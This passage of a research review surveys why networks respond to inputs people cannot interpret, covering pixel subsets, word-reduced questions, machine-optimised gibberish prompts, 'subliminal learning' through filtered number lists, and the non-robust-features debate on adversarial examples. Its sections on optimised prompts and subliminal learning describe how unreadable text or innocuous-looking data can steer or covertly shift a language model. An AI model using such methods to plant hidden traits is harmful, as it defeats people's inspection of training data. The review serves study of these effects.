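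Some newer networks do not fit the pattern, because they need less of a picture than older ones but are more accurate. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, compared 15 networks of five designs on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Their program repeatedly covers different blocks of a picture to find which pixels matter most for the answer, then adds pixels in that order until the network gives its original label. On average, EVA and ConvNext networks needed only 5% to 8% of the picture, while the older Inception networks needed 23% to 25%. EVA and ConvNext classified 88% to 89% of the labelled pictures correctly, compared with 80% to 84% for Inception.

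Kelly and colleagues suggest that the small subsets may be a sign of overfitting. They also note that a network can have a small subset only if it tolerates mostly blank pictures, and that Inception may cope less well with them. If so, a small subset is partly a sign of robustness. They repeated the comparison on 50 pictures from another collection, Caltech-256, but the networks had received further training on that collection, so this check doesn't decide between the two explanations.

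Kelly and colleagues also found that misclassified pictures had slightly larger subsets than correctly classified ones, by 2.6% of the picture, whereas Carter and colleagues had found smaller ones. Carter's study counts a subset as sufficient only if the network reaches a fixed confidence on it, while Kelly's requires only the same top label, even with low confidence. Despite this looser requirement, Kelly's program needed 24% of the picture for Inception v3 to keep its label, while Carter's needed only 9% for 90% confidence in the pictures it used. The size of a subset therefore depends on the definition of sufficiency and the search method as well as the network.

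Carter's finding that different networks have different sufficient pixels does still hold for the newer networks. Kelly and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets A and B as 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), which is 0 for no shared pixels and 1 for identical sets. The overlap averaged only 0.14 to 0.30 between the best networks of each design.

### What overinterpretation shows

Carter and colleagues conclude that networks overinterpret because the datasets themselves contain these patterns, so they blame the training data more than the networks.

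The data show only that a network trained on whole photographs can confidently label a photograph correctly from a small share of its pixels, in which people seldom recognise anything. The network therefore does not need a recognisable object to answer, whether the input is part of a real photograph or artificial static. Step 3 also requires that the network rely on those pixels when the object is in plain view. A direct test would mask the selected pixels, leave the other 95% of the photograph in place, and see whether the answer changes.

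## Garbled text and number strings that language models respond to

A language model can sometimes answer a question from a few scattered words, just as an image network can label a photograph from a few scattered pixels. Text makes step 3 of the argument easier to examine, because readers can usually say which words ought to matter. When a model answers correctly from text that looks meaningless, it may be using a real pattern in language, a quirk of its own weights, or clues that people could also pick up.

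### Questions cut down to a word or two

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, developed a method called input reduction. It resembles the search for sufficient input subsets, but deletes words instead of masking pixels. Let x be a sentence, x₋ᵢ the same sentence without its i-th word, and f the model's confidence in its original answer. The importance of that word is

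f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ).

The procedure deletes the least important word, recalculates, and carries on for as long as the answer stays the same.

Feng and colleagues tried this on models for three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about a picture, and natural language inference. They shortened only the question or, for inference, the second sentence of the pair. According to one paragraph, Tesla used John Jacob Astor's money to fund his Colorado Springs experiments. The model answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly with 78% confidence, and it gave the same answer with 91% confidence when the question was cut to "did". On average, the shortened texts had about two words.

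Crowd workers did much worse on the shortened texts:

| Task | People's score on full text | People's score on shortened text |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 80.6% | 31.7% |
| Inference, when the second sentence follows | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| Inference, when it neither follows nor contradicts | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| Inference, when it contradicts the first | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| Questions about a picture | 76.1% | 40.6% |

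The models got all of these examples right only because the researchers chose ones the models had already answered correctly, and the method keeps the answer the same.

People also did better than guessing, scoring 47% against 33% when averaged over the three kinds of inference pair. One question about a picture was cut from "What color is the flower?" to "flower?", and someone looking at a yellow flower might well reply "yellow". The word "did" gives no such clue, and there the model was probably falling back on a default answer, since it still had the paragraph and had been trained on questions whose answers were always in the text.

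In another example, a paragraph says that the Broncos practised at Stanford University and the Panthers at San Jose State. The question was where the Broncos practised, but "Broncos" was the least important word to the model's prediction, and removing it barely changed the model's confidence. An engineer could then ask where the Panthers practised. If the model still answers "Stanford University", it has a fault that matters in normal use. The shortened question is a good reason to run that test, but it doesn't show how the model would answer.

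Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be unsure about fragments. They trained the models further to be as uncertain as possible about the shortened texts. For questions about paragraphs, the average shortened question then grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, while accuracy on full questions barely changed, from 77.4% to 78.0%.

### Sentences in the wrong order

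In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled the words in both sentences of each inference pair so that no word stayed in its original position. In one pair, the second sentence, "There are boats close to bars and restaurants", became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats". RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, still judged that it followed from the first sentence, which was also scrambled.

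They made 100 shuffled versions of every pair. For 98.7% of the pairs, RoBERTa gave the right answer to at least one version, although it was right on only 90.6% of the unshuffled pairs. The 98.7% sounds remarkable but means very little. A program that guessed at random among the three answers would miss all 100 times with probability

(2/3)¹⁰⁰,

which is practically zero, so it would score almost 100%.

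In the same experiment, RoBERTa was right about 71% of the shuffled versions when it had been right about the original pair, and 38% when it had been wrong. A model that ignored word order would score 100% and 0%, because shuffling would never change its answer. RoBERTa therefore did use word order, but much less than the task seems to require.

Two experts labelled 200 of the shuffled pairs and scored 58% and 38%. The test used only pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly, so the comparison favours the model. The first expert could clearly get some meaning from the shuffled text, but the second did little better than guessing, so whether these sentences count as uninterpretable depends on the expert.

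RoBERTa and two similar models were more often right when shuffling put a word next to the kinds of words that usually surround it, such as a noun beside an adjective. Sinha and colleagues take this as a sign that the models, too, partly reconstruct the grammar from the words.

Their attempt to remove these responses is also a small test of step 4, the claim that models with strange features fail on new kinds of data. They trained RoBERTa to make its predictions on shuffled pairs as uncertain as possible. The share of pairs for which it answered at least one shuffled version correctly fell from 98% to 33%, while accuracy on normal pairs stayed at about 91%. On three harder sets of pairs from a different source, accuracy went from 45.6% to 47.0%, from 27.1% to 25.8%, and from 26.8% to 24.3%. Reducing the strange responses did not make the model generalise better. It may only have learned to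 detect shuffling, much as Nguyen's retrained image network partly learned to detect how a picture was made.

Newer models still seem to get more from words than from their order. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) scrambled fixed expressions that normally have only one correct order. Models frequently explained what an expression meant but failed to restore its order, though people often can.

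### Prompts written by a search program

A language model processes a prompt, the text a user gives it, as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers can search for the prompt that is best at producing a desired output. The usual program starts with a string of tokens and uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would make that output more likely. It tests a batch of them, keeps the best, and repeats. The resulting prompt usually looks like gibberish.

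*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) compared machine-made prompts with human ones on recalling facts. To find out which continent a place belongs to, a person might write the place's name followed by "belongs to the continent of". The search program instead followed the name with "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough". Across 24 kinds of fact, OPT-1.3b, a language model from 2022, completed 28.8% of facts correctly with human prompts and 46.1% with machine-made ones. It reached 58.0% when the program could use any numerical inputs, including ones that match no token in the vocabulary.

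The machine-made prompts had an advantage, because the program had tuned them on up to 1,000 examples of each kind of fact. But when the researchers ran the same search on untrained copies of OPT-1.3b, the resulting token prompts almost always scored 0%. So the gibberish draws on something the model learned from text, not just on the network's design.

Human and machine-made prompts also activated largely different units, and Kervadec and colleagues suspect that the model has acquired a separate pathway for unnatural text. Later work only partly supports this idea. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, could reliably distinguish the two kinds of prompt using a few of a model's activations. But switching off the units whose activity differed most between the two generally disrupted ordinary prompts about as much as optimised ones.

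### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for gibberish that does the same job as a particular ordinary prompt. They collected 100 of a model's answers to the original prompt, then searched for another prompt that made those answers as likely as possible. They measured the difference between the two prompts as the average, over the answers, of

log P(answer | original) − log P(answer | substitute),

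which is about 0 when the prompts have the same effect.

One of their original prompts was "Name two ways to aerate soil." The search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which scored 3.7. For comparison, they showed GPT-4 the answers and asked it to guess the prompt. It suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which scored 19.4. A typical answer was therefore about 40 times less likely under the gibberish than under the original (e³·⁷ ≈ 40), and about 270 million times less likely under GPT-4's version. The ratios are this large partly because the differences multiply across an answer's many tokens.

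The gibberish also preserves the request for exactly two ways, which is missing from GPT-4's fluent question, because "két" is Hungarian for "two". Someone who reads both languages could probably work out most of the prompt, so it is a poor example of text that only a machine can understand. The best-performing searches also started from GPT-4's guess, which helps explain why so many twins contain recognisable words.

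Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) analysed 208 such prompts in *Evil twins are not that evil*. Each had ten tokens and made the model Pythia-6.9B produce one exact continuation. In 73% of them, at least one token could be removed without changing the continuation. The last token mattered most and usually led naturally into the continuation. Changing "Phoenix" to "Toronto" in one prompt changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada", so the model was using the meaning of that word. The four researchers also marked which tokens looked important. The marked tokens had a median of 2 replacements that left the output unchanged, compared with 15 for the others. The researchers had already seen the continuation, so this shows that people can make some sense of the prompts once they know the output, as with the red stitching in the "baseball" image.

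The two teams disagree about how many of a twin's tokens matter. Melamed and colleagues found that replacing single tokens with a marker for an unknown word generally disrupted optimised prompts more than ordinary ones, which suggests that nearly every token matters. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 common tokens in each position and found at least one harmless replacement for 76% of the tokens. Both can be right, since a position may need some token from a broad group but not a particular one.

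Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete, on average, 61% of the tokens in ordinary English prompts and still get the same continuation. The remaining text often read like a telegram or a list of words. A model can therefore respond to a sentence much as it responds to gibberish, which supports step 3 better than the gibberish alone does.

### Why the search produces gibberish

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that unreadable prompts come from the question the search asks. Let q be a prompt and a the desired answer. The usual search looks for the q that maximises P(a | q), however improbable q is as a piece of language. If we want to know which question somebody probably asked, we should use Bayes' rule:

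P(q | a) ∝ P(a | q) × P(q).

Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 50% after a normal question and 60% after a string of junk. The usual search picks the input that makes the answer most probable, so it chooses the junk. But if the normal question is a billion times more probable as language, then by Bayes' rule it is far more probable than the junk given the answer.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested this on 371 questions with a small Llama model, using a method that samples prompts according to both terms. The model scored these prompts as much closer to real questions in naturalness, and they made the answers only slightly less likely than the real questions did. The optimised gibberish is thus a selection of extreme cases from a huge number of possible prompts. It shows that a model can respond to strange strings, but gives little evidence of how often the model uses anything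 strange when it processes normal text.

### Whether garbled prompts work on other models

If gibberish exploits a quirk of one model's weights, it should fail on other models. The evidence is mixed. In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) found that prompts optimised on one model lost accuracy on another. Prompts optimised on a mixture of models transferred well, and the prompts that worked on more models contained more English words.

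Evil twins transfer better between models. Melamed and colleagues made 100 of them with Vicuna-7B and gave them to other models, and GPT-4 judged whether each response faithfully answered the original prompt. Vicuna-7B itself got the top rating on 71 prompts, Gemini Pro on 75, GPT-4 on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36. The other models are clearly responding to something in the strings, but with prompts like the one about soil, it may just be the words that survive from the original.

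Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for garbled strings from which two small models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, could reconstruct an original passage. They asked models questions in normal language about the garbled passages. One set covered invented facts, so that models could not answer from memory, and the other contained simple arithmetic problems. As a control, they used the text from which the search started, which was the original words in random order with some exclamation marks added.

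| Average accuracy | Original text | Shuffled words | Optimised gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, the two search models | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Invented facts, five other models | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Arithmetic, the two search models | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Arithmetic, five other models | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The other models scored well above the shuffled-word control, so the search added something that also helped models it was not run on. On arithmetic, the other models did better than the two used in the search. That would be surprising if the strings worked by exploiting quirks of those two models, but it makes sense if the strings are hard to read and better models are better at reading them.

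Duan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the mechanism. The models gave more weight to tokens from the original passage than to the noise, and seemed to connect the words once given the question. Performance was much worse when the researchers excluded the original words from the search. The strings are partly damaged English, so the claim that people cannot understand them needs a test like the ones Dujmović ran on images. Researchers could show people a string and several similar passages, and ask which passage the string came from.

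Garbled text can also be useful for training. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, with the instructions normal, garbled or missing. On a mixture of standard tests, Llama-3-70B scored 76.0% after training on normal instructions, 74.8% on garbled ones and 63.1% with none. The smaller Llama-3-8B scored 55.7%, 54.7% and 51.6%, so a large part of what it learned came from the answers.

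These searches need access to a model's weights, which companies do not release for most leading models. The newest model that Duan and colleagues tested, GPT-4o, dates from 2024 and is far behind the best models of late 2026. If stronger models read damaged text better, current ones may respond to even more of it. Those responses would reflect skill, so a confident response to gibberish would be a less reliable sign of failure.

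### Number lists that pass on a preference

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect for which partial reading is not a plausible explanation. They called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeats the experiment in these steps:

1. Take a language model and tell it "You love cats." This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue lists of numbers, and filter out anything that refers to the trait.
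3. Take the same original model, without the instruction, and train it on 10,000 of these lists. This is the student.
4. Ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student sometimes picks up the teacher's preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models.

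They also proved a result that helps to explain why the shared start matters. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + Δ, where Δ is a small change. For any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the table of rates at which each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small training step to copy the teacher's output, its weights change by

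δ = η JᵀJΔ,

where η is the step size. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, we multiply the two changes together:

Δ · δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The result is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If Δ came from a small training step towards liking cats, copying the teacher's numbers also pushes the student in that direction, or at least not in the opposite one. A student with a different starting point has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

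The proof covers a teacher whose weights have changed, but the teacher in the steps above has the same weights as the student and has only been given an instruction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* proposes that in this case the student learns a steering vector from the teacher's lists. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that, when added to a model's activations, shifts the model's behaviour in some direction. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise finds that students copy their teachers' individual activations rather than anything at the level of meaning.

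*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training only a small add-on to the weights. If that is right, the effect is less general than the proof suggests. But the explanation is hard to check for OpenAI's models, which produced some of the most reliable results, because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

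The clearest evidence that the numbers have no hidden meaning comes from an experiment without a teacher. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on lists of random numbers between 0 and 999. They estimated how much learning to predict each number would push the model towards naming a particular favourite animal, such as the elephant. They then trained a fresh copy on the same lists, but left some of the numbers that pushed the other way out of the loss. This changed the animal the model named. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between runs of the same training recipe with a different random seed or order of examples. These results are preliminary, but they are hard to reconcile with any general link between particular numbers and elephants.

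Subliminal learning is therefore the best evidence in this section for a quirk of a model's own weights. It is weaker evidence for step 3, because the number lists changed the student's weights earlier and are not in its input when it answers the question about animals. An engineer who read the training data would find only numbers, and a test on more number lists would probably not reveal the new preference either. Somebody would have to ask the model about animals to find it.

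## Predictive features that tiny changes can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues argue that the tiny change to the photograph reverses faint patterns that go with the category in ordinary photographs, and that the network uses these patterns because they help it answer correctly. Many other researchers blamed adversarial examples on faults in the network. The experiments by Ilyas and colleagues are the strongest evidence that features people cannot interpret can work on new images, at least on images from the same source as the training data.

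### Useful features and robust features

Suppose there are two categories, written y = +1 and y = −1. For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature f turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is useful if, for some ρ above zero,

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ,

which means that f tends to be positive for one category and negative for the other. Now let an opponent add a change δ to each image, choosing the most harmful one from a set of allowed changes. The feature is robustly useful if, for some γ above zero,

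average of [the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) over all allowed δ] ≥ γ.

A feature is non-robust if it is useful but the opponent can push this second average below zero.

For example, suppose each input has 100 faint coordinates, each equal to 0.1y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and one clear coordinate equal to y plus the same kind of noise. The faint coordinates add up to 10y on average, with a standard deviation of √100 = 10. Their sum has the same sign as y about 84% of the time, and so does the clear coordinate. If an opponent shifts every coordinate by 0.2 against y, the average sum moves by 100 × 0.2 = 20, from 10y to −10y.

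| Feature | Average of y · f | Right sign | Average after the shift | Right sign after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the 100 faint coordinates | 0.71 | 84% | −0.71 | 16% |
| The clear coordinate | 0.71 | 84% | 0.57 | 79% |

The two features are equally useful, but only the clear coordinate is robust. Each faint coordinate has the right sign just 54% of the time, so someone who looked at them one by one would see hardly any pattern. The ordinary training objective does not favour the clear coordinate, because both features lower the loss by the same amount.

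### A training set restricted to robust features

If non-robust features make networks vulnerable, removing them from the training data should make a network less vulnerable. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to choose them:

1. Take a training photograph and record the network's activations at the last stage before the category scores.
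2. Pick another training photograph at random, whatever its category.
3. Adjust the pixels of the random photograph until its activations nearly match the recorded ones.
4. Give the result the label of the photograph from step 1.

The researchers started each image from a random photograph, so features that the adversarially trained network does not use should stay as they were in that photograph, where they have nothing to do with the label. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples. As a control, they built a second dataset using a standard network in place of the adversarially trained one. Feather and colleagues later used much the same method to make metamers, but started from noise instead of photographs.

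The table gives accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test photographs, unaltered and after attacks of two sizes. An attack's size is the Euclidean length of its pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A change of size 0.5 spread evenly over a photograph alters each colour value by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Training | No attack | Size 0.25 | Size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on the original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
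| Adversarial, on the original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, on the robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, on the control dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data made an ordinarily trained network much harder to fool, though it was still much easier to fool than an adversarially trained one. Images in the control dataset mostly resemble the random photographs they started from, so their labels look wrong to people, yet a network trained on them classified almost 88% of normal photographs correctly.

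### Photographs with labels that look wrong

The best-known experiment in the paper makes the same point with much smaller changes to the photographs:

1. Train a standard network on the original photographs.
2. Take a training photograph and give it a new label. In one dataset the new label is random. In the other it is the next category on the list, so that birds become "cat", cats become "deer" and deer become "dog".
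3. Change the photograph very slightly, by at most 0.5 for CIFAR-10, so that the network gives it the new label.
4. Train a new network on the altered photographs with their new labels.
5. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10 and with nine groups of animals from ImageNet:

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet animals |
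|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, next-category labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret than the ImageNet results because the ImageNet groups are very unequal in size, with dogs accounting for 118 of the 203 original categories.

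The labels look wrong only if the images are judged by their visible features. Every altered bird labelled "cat" contains the faint patterns that led the original network to classify it as a cat. If those patterns also occur in normal photographs of cats, a new network that learns to associate them with "cat" will recognise normal cats. In the next-category dataset, animals that look like cats are labelled "deer", so visible features cannot explain the success of a network trained on it.

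In the example with 101 coordinates, shifting every coordinate by 0.2 against y and then reversing the label makes the faint coordinates point to the new label as strongly as they pointed to the old one, while the clear coordinate still points to the old label. Tested on unaltered inputs, a learner that relied on the faint coordinates would be right 84% of the time, compared with 16% for one that relied on the clear coordinate, because it would have learned to predict the opposite of the label that coordinate points to. The best rule for the relabelled data uses both kinds of coordinate and is right about 56% of the time on unaltered inputs, because their contributions partly cancel out. This may be why real networks score lower with next-category labels than with random ones.

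Ilyas and colleagues also measured which of the two associations the new network had learned. On unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, it gave the true category 43.7% of the time and the next category 16.2%. They then rebuilt the dataset using an adversarially trained network. Such small changes rarely alter that network's answers, so the rebuilt images contained few useful faint patterns. A network trained on these images learned from what was visible, giving the true category 5.8% of the time and the next category 65.5%.

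The experiment avoids the leak in Carter's results on small pixel subsets because the test photographs were unaltered. The new network can score well on them only if ordinary photographs contain something it learned to use from the relabelled images.

This explanation also accounts for transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool others. Networks trained on similar data probably learn similar non-robust features, so a change that reverses those features will affect all of them. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues made a next-category dataset with a ResNet-50 and used it to train networks of five designs. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from the dataset.

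### Leaks and copies

The online journal Distill invited six comments on the paper. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that two of the commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, began as sceptics but independently reproduced the relabelled-dataset result.

The size of the effect varies. With next-category labels on CIFAR-10, Nakkiran's networks scored 33.2% when he limited the total size of the change and 23.7% when he limited the change to each pixel. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues got 33.4% in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). All three scores are at least twice what guessing would give. But in Nakkiran's 23.7% case, the network chose the next category more often than the correct one (40.4% of the time), so networks do not always prefer the faint patterns.

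Goh (2019) suggested in *Robust Feature Leakage* that visible features might be leaking into the altered images. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can move it by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature is uncorrelated with them before the attack. Afterwards, it averages 0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for images labelled "dog". A network could learn the right association from this small difference and then apply it to real cats, where the feature is ten times stronger.

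To measure the leak, Goh trained a simple classifier that could use only ten robust features. It scored 23.5% after training on the random-label dataset, so robust features probably account for some of the 63.3% accuracy reached by training on that dataset. A more complex classifier might have extracted more from them. After training on the next-category dataset, the simple classifier scored 6.8%, worse than guessing.

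Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they designed the next-category dataset to deal with this problem. An attack that moves a feature from 1 to 0.9 leaves it still strongly associated with the old category, so visible features mislead a network trained on that dataset. The reply is convincing, but it makes the lower figure of 43.7% the better evidence.

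Another commentator, Eric Wallace, showed that networks can learn from other kinds of wrong labels, including another network's mistakes. This suggests that the new network may be copying the old one through the labels. Engstrom and colleagues agree that it copies the old network's features, but point out that this helps only if those features work on ordinary photographs. In their example, a network associates green backgrounds with frogs, so it labels a horse on grass "frog". A network trained on such mistakes would also learn to associate green with frogs, and would recognise some real frogs because many appear against green.

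### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features of the category they are misclassified as. He changed each photograph so that one network gave a chosen wrong answer while ten other networks of the same design still gave the right one. These changes fooled the attacked network at least 98% of the time but gave a newly trained network the same wrong answer less than 2% of the time. Ordinary attacks transferred to a new network 52% or 82% of the time, depending on how he limited the change.

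He then repeated the next-category experiment with these examples. The new networks labelled less than 3% of ordinary photographs correctly and gave 71% to 76% of ordinary photographs the next category. They had learned from the visible content, since the changes contained nothing they could use to recognise ordinary photographs.

Nakkiran also built a task with no subtle patterns. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little noise, and 10% have the wrong label. A simple rule based on brightness would withstand changes 90 times larger than those that fooled the ResNet18 he trained. The network was robust after one pass through the training data but became fragile as it memorised the wrong labels. Adversarial examples can therefore come from overfitting, even when the data contain no fragile features.

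Engstrom and colleagues accept this, and say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also point out that other networks were not fooled by Nakkiran's examples and learned nothing from them, as their own explanation of transfer predicts.

To measure how common each type is, Crawford's team trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and measured how much an attack changed the copies' average output. They divided that change by the typical difference in output between real photographs from the two categories. A score near 0 means the attack exploits a quirk of one network, which they call an adversarial bug. A score of 1 means the copies respond as they would to a real change of category.

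For a standard ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, 64% of the successful examples from the weakest attack scored below 0.1. The share fell to 40% when the attack could change each pixel by 3 brightness steps out of 255, and to 0.2% at 8 steps. Very small attacks therefore rely heavily on bugs, while larger ones mostly use features that the copies share.

The two types also respond differently to small rotations, crops and changes of colour. After such changes, ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time, but examples made with Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label about 86% of the time. Crawford and colleagues also tried a training method that looks for weights that can vary slightly with little effect on the loss. It removed many of the bugs but left the shared non-robust features in place, and changes just as small could still manipulate them.

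### Whether the definition picks out the right features

The definition of a non-robust feature has a flaw, which Goh (2019) describes in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. For a feature that is a weighted sum of coordinates, Goh shows that robust usefulness equals ordinary usefulness minus a penalty. If the opponent can shift each coordinate by ε, this becomes

average of y · f(x) − ε × (sum of the sizes of the weights) / (standard deviation of the weighted sum).

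For the 100 faint coordinates, this gives 0.71 − 0.2 × 100 / 14.1 = −0.71, as in the table above. Goh combined many weak patterns into a similar feature that distinguishes photographs of trucks from photographs of frogs. The definition is meant to cover cases like this.

The definition also covers a less interesting case, in which a robust feature is mixed with noise. Suppose we take the clear coordinate and add 0.1 times each of 100 coordinates of pure noise. The resulting feature has the right sign 76% of the time, but only 20% after the shift of 0.2. It counts as non-robust, although its only predictive part, the clear coordinate, is robust. Nakkiran goes further and calls the definition vacuous, because under it every dataset has non-robust features.

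Engstrom and colleagues admit that their definition allows such mixtures, but argue that their experiment rules them out as the explanation. An attack on this feature would mostly change the noise, and the clear part would still match the old category. A network trained on next-category labels would then learn to link the clear part to the wrong category, and would fail on normal photographs. The actual networks did much better than guessing, so the faint patterns must have been predictive themselves.

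### Pieces of visible features

People may fail to recognise a non-robust feature because they see it out of context. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many such features respond to small parts of things people can see, such as a cat's whiskers or the texture of a dog's nose, rather than to quirks of the dataset unrelated to the visible animal.

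To find out, the researchers trained networks on the two relabelled datasets, so that only non-robust features would help. They then used the matching method described above to make test images containing only an adversarially trained network's features. If the two sets of features were unrelated, the networks should do no better than guessing on these images. With random labels, they scored 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. With next-category labels, which rule out the leak that Goh found, they scored 11% to 14%. This effect is small, but unrelated features should have produced a score below 10%, because these networks had learned to associate the visible features with the wrong category.

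Springer and colleagues also found that networks share robust features more than non-robust ones. A standard network scored 58% on test images built from another standard network's features, and 80% on images built from the features of a slightly robust network. Attacks designed to produce a particular wrong answer also transferred much better when made with a slightly robust network.

If whiskers are part of the explanation, attacked images make the features look more alien than they are. An attack may strengthen whisker-like texture all over a photograph of a bird, where it looks like noise to people, even though the same texture on a cat would be part of an animal they recognise.

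### Networks trained in other ways

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a truly useful feature should help a network however it learns. They tried ordinary training with labels and three methods that do not use labels: matching different versions of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. With each method, they trained a network on a dataset built from robust or non-robust features, then added a simple classifier on top and tested it on normal photographs. They divided each score by the score the same method achieved after training on normal photographs.

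On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of their value under all four methods, while non-robust features kept only 31% under the worst method. By the same measure, the original study's networks, which learned from labels, kept about 90% with robust features and 92% with non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that depend on the training method. They also found that adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods.

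This is good evidence that non-robust features depend on how a network learns as well as on the data, but weaker evidence that they are useless. In these datasets, the visible content has little to do with the label, and nothing in training without labels favours a faint pattern over a clearly visible object such as a frog. Li's team also made non-robust images with a network that had learned by matching versions of the same image. A new network trained on these images in the same way reached 60% accuracy, but one trained with labels reached only 19%. Training without labels can therefore also find predictive patterns that look like noise to people, but they differ from the ones found by training with labels.

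They also criticise the robust dataset. Under a stronger set of attacks, an ordinary network trained on their version of it kept only 19% accuracy at size 0.5. They infer that robust features are not enough to make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues found a similar gap. When the attack could change each pixel by 8 steps, accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. But over 90% of the successful attacks scored above 0.1 on their measure, so most were not bugs. They conclude that the robust dataset still contains non-robust features, because a robust feature can consist of many fragile parts, which an ordinarily trained network learns again.

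This supports the idea that the two types of feature overlap, but it also weakens Springer's test. If images made by the matching method still contain non-robust features, a network might have recognised those features directly.

### Overlapping features inside the network

Two recent papers look for the cause in how networks store information. They use "feature" for something the network represents, such as fur, which it stores as a direction in the space of its activations. A network can store more features than it has activations if their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Let h be the list of activations, vᵢ the direction of feature i (with length 1), and aᵢ the strength with which that feature is present. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

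vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. This sum is interference. In a normal photograph most features are absent, so it stays small. But suppose "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features, and an attacker raises each of those by 0.1. The reading for "cat" rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, although the image contains nothing more of a cat than before.

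Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on small artificial networks that represented many categories with few activations. They calculated the best attack from the overlaps alone, and real attacks pointed in almost the same direction, with similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical. Attacks made for one network worked on a second network 5% of the time when their overlaps differed and 98% of the time when their overlaps were most alike. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that vulnerability can have other causes.

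Gorton and Lewis (2025) think that superposition, the overlap between features in a network, may be the main cause of vulnerability to adversarial attacks (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*). In their small networks, more overlap made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. They had only indirect evidence for a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. The activations of more robust versions were easier to break down into a few separate features, as expected if those versions had less overlap. Gorton and Lewis could not control the overlap in a real network, so they could not show that it causes the vulnerability there.

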